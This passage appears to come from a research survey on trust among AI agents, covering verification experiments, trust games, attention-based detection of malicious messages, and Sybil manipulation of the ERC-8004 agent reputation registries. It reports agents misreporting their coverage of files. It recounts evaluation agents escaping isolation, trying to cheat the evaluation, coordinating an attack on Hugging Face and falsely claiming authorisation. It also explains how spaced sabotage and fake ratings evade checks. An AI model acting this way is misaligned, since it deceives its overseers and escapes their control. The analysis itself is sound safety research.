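Four models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when all their teammates proved reliable. This drop was measured across the whole team, so it does not show trust in a particular agent, and it comes from only five runs per model. The models' responses to failure are better evidence of directed trust. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focused their checks on the agent that had failed. The two Claude models spread their checks across the team as before, so they also checked honest teammates because of another agent's mistake.

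The models responded to the spacing of failures as well as their number. When an agent had failed twice in a row, Sonnet later directed 57% of its checks at that agent, compared with 24% when the two failures were far apart, even though the second failure was more recent in the spaced case. A Beta model with decaying evidence would predict the opposite. An attacker could draw fewer checks by spacing out its sabotage.

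Checking more did not always make an agent safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reduced its checks and did worst in every scenario with failures. 99% of its deaths came from indecision rather than a wrong password.

### Money sent to people, users and machines

In the trust game used in *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), a model starts with 10 dollars and chooses how many of them to give the other player. That player receives three times this amount and can give back as much of it as it likes. The model gains money if it gets back more than a third of the tripled sum.

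The researchers first trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about people who use AI assistants. In one set, most users wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit them. They call the resulting models prosocial and antisocial. Without a record of past exchanges, the prosocial models sent more money to unfamiliar people and AI users than the antisocial models did, and the difference was smaller when the other player was an AI agent. The next table shows the dollars sent after the models read a record of ten past exchanges.

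| Other player and its record | Prosocial models | Antisocial models |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| User of an AI assistant, generous | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Random device, generous | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Person, exploitative | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Random device, exploitative | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The antisocial models sent an AI user half as much as they sent another person with the same record, so a good record did not cancel out what the models had learned about AI users. Because the researchers created that belief through training, a developer who only changes the label in a prompt should not expect effects of this size.

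Bad records did not consistently reduce what the models sent. After three exploitative exchanges, both the prosocial and the antisocial models sent a person nothing. After ten, the antisocial models still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial models sent 4.3 dollars, although more evidence of exploitation should have kept the amount at zero. Both kinds also sent more than half of their money to a device that had returned little. Trust cannot explain that, but generosity might, because whatever the device did not return went to another participant. A transfer in a trust game therefore reflects willingness to give as well as trust.

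Some results did not carry over to a second model, OLMo 3.1. Its antisocial version also sent more to an exploitative device than to an exploitative person, but its prosocial version sent the device even more.

### Reading trust from a model's attention

An agent without a record could try to judge the message itself. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, do this by looking inside a monitoring model, which may be separate from the agents. As a language model reads, components called attention heads assign a weight to each token (a word or part of a word) according to how much it should affect the next step. For a message $M$ of $|M|$ tokens, the attention it receives from head $h$ in layer $l$ is the geometric mean of those weights:

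$$\text{Attn}^{l,h}(M) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{|M|} \alpha_i^{l,h}\right)^{1/|M|}$$

Untrustworthy messages tended to receive more attention, and different faults activated different attention heads. The researchers averaged the attention across layers and trained six simple classifiers on the averages, one each for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and language quality. The system blocks a message if any classifier's score is too high. It also keeps a record of each agent's flagged messages and removes the agent if more than 80% of its messages were flagged over the last 20 queries.

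The A-Trust method caught 77–90% of malicious messages across four kinds of attack and flagged 7–10% of messages in runs without an attack. A model asked to rate the messages caught only 50–68%, but A-Trust had an advantage because its classifiers were trained on labelled examples. The system also sent uncertain factual cases to another model with web search, so attention alone was not enough to determine whether a claim was true.

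The system used agent records to identify every malicious agent without misidentifying any honest ones, but the attackers misbehaved persistently. Suppose the system catches 80% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 8% of honest ones. If a hijacked coding agent attacks in every second message, the system flags about 44% of its messages, well below the threshold for removal. The records can also count against the wrong agent. One attack altered messages in transit, so the agent the system removed may have done nothing wrong.

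### Overclaiming without intent to deceive

An agent's own description is usually the first evidence others have about it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* argues that agents may overstate their abilities because they misjudge them. It calls the result "confident-wrong", meaning a fluent but incorrect answer with no sign of doubt.

The paper's simulation assumes that providers that invest in quality succeed 92% of the time and the others 55%, but that all can advertise the same skill. When callers accepted the advertisements without screening, investing in quality was unprofitable, and average reliability fell to 55%. Screening providers through test tasks or independent evaluations kept average reliability near 92%, as long as an incapable provider had to spend more to pass than it gained by overclaiming. A chain of five agents produced a correct result about 5% of the time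 without screening, and above 80% of the time with screening and a check at each step that caught half of the errors.

This argument fits dishonest providers better than mistaken ones. The proofs assume that each provider knows its own reliability and drops a false claim when keeping it would leave the provider worse off. An agent that mistakenly believes it can summarise contracts has no reason to drop the claim. Test tasks could still expose this agent by catching its errors rather than by changing its incentives.

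*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined a related question, whether real models overstate the work they have done. It recorded which files Claude and GPT agents opened when they had a collection to go through. The agents honestly reported incomplete coverage in only 19.6% of the runs in which they skipped files. More capable models were no more honest about it.

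More Claude runs covered every file when the agents were required to delegate, but a larger share of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. With GPT models, nearly all incomplete runs ended in a misleading report whether or not delegation was required. The experiment cannot show whether any agent meant to deceive, but the risk to a planner that reads "all files reviewed" is the same in either case.

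### Estimating trust, stating it and acting on it

A model can form a reasonable estimate of another agent and not act on it. After ten generous exchanges with an AI user, the prosocial and antisocial models of Kumar, Eilender and Anderson both expected about 15 dollars back if they sent all 10 dollars, but the antisocial models sent less than half as much as the prosocial ones. By contrast, *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) inferred how trustworthy GPT-4.1 implicitly expects others to be, and found that this helped predict how much money the model itself returned.

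Even choosing the right partner may not improve an agent's work. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one text passage each. Two of the passages were useful and four were irrelevant. Over three rounds, each agent could read another agent's latest answer and revise its own. An algorithm outside the language models chose whom each agent consulted, and it learned from scores based on the correct answers.

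When the algorithm kept its memory from 40 earlier questions, agents consulted other agents that held useful passages more often. The increase was 4.9 percentage points with Qwen3-32B and 4.1 with Gemma 4 31B. The quality of final answers changed by −1.3 and +0.2 points respectively on a 100-point scale, and both changes could be due to chance. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Each question also required both useful passages, and agents could share only their answers, so a well-chosen peer could still be wrong. An agent that received a better answer also had to recognise it as better and adopt it.

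To measure how far the planner trusts the coder, a developer should therefore look at how often the planner accepts patches without checking them, rather than at its statements about the coder. To judge whether that trust is justified, the developer also needs to know how often the unchecked patches fail.

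## Reputation and trust in deployed systems

In a deployed system, people and agents have their own reasons for the ratings they give. Researchers can count the ratings and sometimes trace who wrote them, but they don't control who rates whom, so they often have to guess why a pattern appears. Online marketplaces for people had this problem long before AI agents did, and eBay addressed it by treating buyers' ratings of sellers differently from sellers' ratings of buyers.

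### Ratings in both directions on eBay

eBay buyers and sellers used to rate each other after a sale. The two ratings concerned different risks, since the buyer might receive a bad item and the seller might never be paid. But a buyer who left a negative rating could get one back, so fear of retaliation affected the ratings.

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, found that this reciprocity distorts which ratings people give and their content, and makes trade less efficient. They studied feedback patterns on eBay and other platforms, then ran laboratory experiments in which they changed how feedback reached the traders. The changes made reputations more accurate and increased trust. The platform data show how people behave when real money is involved, but the experiments are better evidence that the flow of information causes the distortion.

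Fear of retaliation can improve a bad seller's reputation by keeping buyers quiet. Suppose a seller disappoints 10 of 100 buyers. If everyone reports honestly, 90% of the ratings are positive and the Beta estimate of the seller's reliability is 0.89. If eight of the ten unhappy buyers leave no rating, 90 of 92 ratings are positive and the estimate rises to 0.97.

In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers. Buyers could then complain without risking a bad rating in return, but sellers lost a way to warn one another about buyers who don't pay. A platform could instead hide both ratings until both sides have submitted theirs, which would preserve feedback about buyers as well as sellers.

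Users of the exchange Bitcoin OTC also seemed to rate others the way those others had rated them. A formula that treats every rating as a judgement of the other party's work can therefore count courtesy or revenge as evidence about that work.

### The ERC-8004 registries

The largest experiment of this kind with AI agents runs on public blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain together. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for Ethereum, one of these blockchains, that would let agents from different organisations find and judge one another. The programs that implement it, called contracts, have been live on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). The standard has three parts:

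- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, its description and the places where others can reach it, such as an A2A Agent Card.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback about registered agents.
- The Validation Registry lets an agent ask for an independent check of its work, for example by having someone run the job again, and stores the result.

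Only the first two registries have produced data to study. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no Validation Registry on the main networks up to 13 May 2026. The missing registry would test an agent's work directly instead of relying on a customer's opinion.

The owner of a registered identity can also transfer its token to someone else or change the registration file, and the feedback stays with the token. A buyer of the coder's token would acquire a good record that another operator had earned. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes an agent's protocol identity from its economic identity, meaning roughly who is behind it, and points out that the registry provides only the first. For a planner that relies on the coder's record, a sale the old owner agreed to can have the same effect as a hijacking.

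#### What a feedback record holds

Each record has six fields:

$$f = (a, c, v, d, t_1, t_2)$$

Here $a$ is the rated agent and $c$ is the client, the address that submitted the feedback. An address is an account on the blockchain, controlled by a secret key, and anyone can create as many as they like. The value is a whole number $v$ with the decimal point moved $d$ places to the left, so $v = 9977$ and $d = 2$ means 99.77. The two tags, $t_1$ and $t_2$, are free text such as "quality" or "uptime". The record can also link to a file with details such as proof of payment or the task number.

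A client can revoke its feedback, for instance if it later discovers a backdoor in a patch it had praised. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) counted 980 feedback records from 197 addresses and found that nobody had revoked any of them.

The client is the truster and the rated agent is the trustee. The planner can use the registry to report on the coder's patches. The coder can use it to report that the planner sent harmful instructions only if the planner is registered too, and a later draft of the standard, published by Ethereum, no longer requires clients to register. Unregistered clients also limit which formulas can use the data. EigenTrust and maximum flow give weight to raters that others trust, but nobody can rate an address that has no registered agent.

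The contract does not store an overall reputation. A caller names an agent, a list of clients and the tags that interest it, and gets back the mean $m$ of the matching values:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{v_1}{10^{d_1}} + \frac{v_2}{10^{d_2}} + \dots + \frac{v_n}{10^{d_n}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of matching records that nobody has revoked. The caller's list of clients works like a set of seed agents, because clients who aren't on it have no influence. A caller that lists every client gets a plain global average, which anyone with enough addresses can change.

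#### The rule against rating one's own agent

The deployed contract lets anyone rate an agent except the agent's registered owner and any operator the owner has authorised.

Earlier drafts were stricter. In the version by De Rossi and colleagues, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to give feedback on it. This would have blocked false complaints from strangers, but not false praise, since an agent could authorise its own Sybil identities. According to the draft published by Ethereum, the rule only partly prevents spam, and attackers could still inflate the reputation of fake agents. The deployed contract does not require this authorisation, so an attacker can lower a competitor's score as easily as raise its own agent's.

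### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues collected registrations and feedback from the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base networks from the start of the protocol to 13 May 2026. They proposed four conditions that a score must meet before a client can rely on it when attackers are present.

An average rating is meaningful only if the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale. The standard lets developers choose the scale, and they have used the value field for star ratings, yes-or-no checks, response times and dollars of revenue. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were revenue figures.

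Selecting ratings with a single tag does not always make them comparable. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, and the middle half ranged from 4 to 86, because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale. If one client gave the coder 4 out of 5 and another gave it 90 out of 100, the average would be 47, although both clients were satisfied.

The researchers also compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. If the scores measured quality, an agent's scores on the two networks should be related, but the correlation was only 0.05. Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which makes a correlation harder to detect. A client looking only at that network could also hardly tell these agents apart by their scores.

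**Robustness.** A few hostile ratings must not be able to move the score wherever the attacker wants. Suppose an agent has $n$ ratings with a mean of $m$, and an attacker wants a mean of $\tau$. After one more rating of $\tilde v^{*}$, the new mean is $(nm + \tilde v^{*})/(n+1)$. Setting this equal to $\tau$ gives the rating the attacker needs:

$$\tilde v^{*} = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

If the coder has 10 ratings with a mean of 60, a single rating of 390 raises its mean to 90. The contract accepts values from $-10^{38}$ to $10^{38}$, so one rating can outweigh any realistic number of honest ones. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero.

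A limit of 100 on each value would stop such extreme ratings. The attacker would then need $k$ top ratings:

$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau - m}{100 - \tau} \right\rceil$$

For the coder, $k$ is 30, but most real agents have far fewer ratings. In the ratings that seemed to use a hundred-point scale, the median agent on each network needed one more top rating to reach 90, and 68–88% of agents needed five or fewer.

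**Groundedness** requires each rating to reflect a real interaction. On the three networks, 98.7% to 100% of the records contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file at the end of the period, so clients could not reach them through the registry.

Reviewers may have paid without attaching the proof. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made a payment of the type used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web services in digital dollars. Only 6.2% had, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The test can overcount paying customers because it includes payments to anyone, not just to the rated agent. But it would miss a reviewer that had used a free service or paid by another method.

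**Economic soundness** requires that changing a score cost more than the attacker can gain from it. The only cost of submitting feedback is the network's transaction fee, which had a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent needed only one more top rating to pass a score of 90, so these are also the median costs of pushing an agent past that score.

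On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of one rating. The ratio is large mainly because ratings cost almost nothing. Seventy cents is a small sum, and an agent's past income is not the attacker's profit. But a rating would cost the same if the agent handled thousands of dollars, so the weakness would become more serious as agents took on more valuable work.

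### Tracing reviewers by their funding

The rule against rating one's own agent applies only to particular addresses, so an operator can avoid it by rating from a new one. The new address normally needs a little of the network's currency to pay fees, and the blockchain records which address first sent it that currency.

Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer back to the address that first funded it, then to that address's first funder, and so on to a common origin. If address A funded B, and B funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also linked reviewers on different networks that were first funded by the same address. They flagged reviewers who shared an origin in this way as Sybils.

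| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, most rated agents would have no reputation at all without the flagged feedback.

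#### Honest reviewers with a common funder

Accounts with the same funder may have different owners. Many people get their first coins from an exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from the same address. Grouping accounts by funder could therefore link two honest reviewers who used the same exchange. It could also link customers of a platform that creates and funds their accounts, or a person and a friend they once sent coins to. Tracing the money back several steps makes accidental links more likely. Xiong and colleagues ignored funders that were contracts, but they don't say they did the same for exchanges, and they give no error rate for the method.

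The method also misses attackers that fund their addresses through a contract. The researchers found such a case on Base by looking at behaviour. One operator had used a contract to fund 80 addresses, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. Of these addresses, 79 made no further transactions.

Reviewers' behaviour is better evidence of coordination than shared funding alone. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of these ratings were exactly 70. The group produced about three quarters of all feedback on the network. Unrelated customers are very unlikely to behave like this, so the group's ratings were clearly not independent, even if the flag was wrong about some of the other reviewers.

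But coordinated reviewers are not always promoting an agent. A score of 70 is not very favorable, and removing the flagged ratings raised the median score by 9.1 points for agents on BNB Smart Chain that also had other feedback. Some of the reviewers may have been automated monitoring services. A company that scores thousands of agents from several addresses would look much like an attacker in this analysis. In either case, a client would be wrong to count the ratings as separate opinions.

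Signs of promotion are clearer on Ethereum, where removing the flagged feedback lowered scores by a median of 11 points. Among agents that declared a service, the drop was 15.9 points, and 81% had received flagged feedback, compared with 26% of all rated agents. Agents that offer a service probably get more ratings of every kind, which would partly explain why more of them had received flagged feedback, but not why the flagged ratings were so much more favourable than the rest.

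The records with proof of payment are the hardest to interpret. On Base, the funding method flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for records without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proof means little, because nobody verifies it and a reviewer can enter anything. However, 669 of these 770 records contained an identifier that matched an actual payment, and nearly all the payments went into the escrow account of a single marketplace. So either operators paid real money to jobs they controlled, or the method flagged many genuine customers of that marketplace, and the published figures do not show which.

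### The designers' answer and the proposed repairs

The designers of ERC-8004 did not intend the plain average to serve as an agent's reputation. In Ethereum's draft, they warned that results not filtered by reviewer are open to Sybil attacks, and they expected other services to rate the reviewers and calculate more complex scores elsewhere. The deployed contract returns an average only if the caller supplies a list of reviewers. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the proposal and revised their paper using the team's feedback. The paper acknowledges that the specification does not present the raw average as a signal of trust.

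This is a fair answer to the criticism of the average, but it does not fix the data. A new client has no list of good reviewers, and Xiong and colleagues found that the expected services for rating reviewers did not yet exist. Some companies, such as Helixa on Base, calculate their own agent scores, but these help only the clients that use them. Any such service that uses the same feedback must also handle missing evidence and incompatible scales.

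Filtering by reviewer also reduces privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that this filtering requires reviewers to be identifiable on the blockchain, and that observers can combine an agent's token, payment address and other identifiers into a single profile.

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard. The right-hand column of the table gives a weakness that would remain after each one.

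| Proposed change | Problem it addresses | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a unit and a range for each tag | Mixed scales and extreme values | Attackers can still submit many ordinary top ratings |
| Use a median or trimmed average, and limit each reviewer's contribution | One reviewer with extreme or repeated ratings | One operator can use many addresses |
| Require a verified payment or task | Ratings of agents the reviewer never used | An operator can hire its own agent |
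| Make reviewers risk a deposit, or weight them by payments | Ratings that cost almost nothing | A deposit scheme needs someone to judge disputes |
| Limit the total influence of reviewers with a common funder | Many addresses behind one operator | Unrelated customers of an exchange may share one limit |

The limit per reviewer would have mattered in practice, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median offers less protection when an agent has few ratings, because an attacker normally needs to control only about half of them to set it. If an agent has one honest rating, two fake ones are enough.

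Requiring payment makes false ratings more expensive, but an operator that pays its own agent gets most of the money back. If a marketplace charges a 5% fee, faking 100 dollars of business costs 5 dollars. *Anduin* (2026) ranks providers by the flow of settled payments through a graph, and aims to make manipulation cost more as the market grows. *AgentValve* limits how much trust honest agents extend to a whole region of the trust network, and an attacker cannot raise this limit by creating more identities inside the region. Maximum flow gives the same protection. A ranking based on past payments would still favour a hijacked agent, because the payments it received before the attack were genuine.

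### Counts since May

In October, *SoK* (2026), a survey of infrastructure for agent economies, still listed ERC-8004 as a draft standard and described evidence linking feedback to completed work as optional.

Meanwhile the number of ratings has grown. Aspern, a data service that tracks agents and investments on blockchains, reported around 1 December 2026 that it had read 911,582 ratings and that ten addresses had written 34% of them, an average of about 31,000 each. This is Aspern's own count, but a similar concentration appeared in May, when Xiong and colleagues found that only 76 reviewers had written all of the feedback on BNB Smart Chain.

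By Aspern's count, 217,859 of the 236,802 rated agents, or 92%, had exactly one rater. The choice of reputation formula hardly matters for these agents, because each one's reputation comes from a single address. A client that does not know the rater has no other ratings to compare it with.

Aspern also counted 2,358,039 registrations, compared with 173,473 in the data from May. The two totals may cover different networks, so the difference is not a reliable measure of growth. Registration counts are also a poor guide to the number of working agents. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service. On 30 November, Aspern contacted 2,088 computers that were supposed to host agents, and 279 returned a successful response.

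### Unauthenticated messages in the July 2026 incident

Ratings on a blockchain come with proof of which address submitted them, but the messages that agents exchanged during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 had no proof of who sent them. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analyses the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

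The agents chose their own names and could post under any name, so a receiver could not confirm which agent had sent a request. The agents still accepted work from one another, though none had the authority to assign it. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that came directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent.

On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted action. Another noted in its reasoning that a message might be fake because anyone could use any name. Some agents then began to publish public keys next to their names and sign later messages with the matching secret keys. Receivers could check that a signed message came from whoever had published the key, but not who that was, because no trusted party had vouched for the key. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and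 the investigators counted 429 signed messages.

Several agents verified signatures before acting, but at least one apparently did not. It considered running the check, acted on the message anyway and then reported that it had signed authorisation. A valid signature would have shown only that the same key holder had sent the message, not that the sender had the right to approve the action. In controlled experiments, credentials similarly made some models more willing to act on claims, whether the claims were true or false.

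The incident is weaker evidence about trust than those experiments because there is no comparison case in which the agents received the same requests from strangers. About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal OpenAI model, and many were looking for a way to cheat on the evaluation. They may have cooperated because they shared a goal rather than because they trusted a particular sender. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that they may not have caught all of those agents' mistakes.
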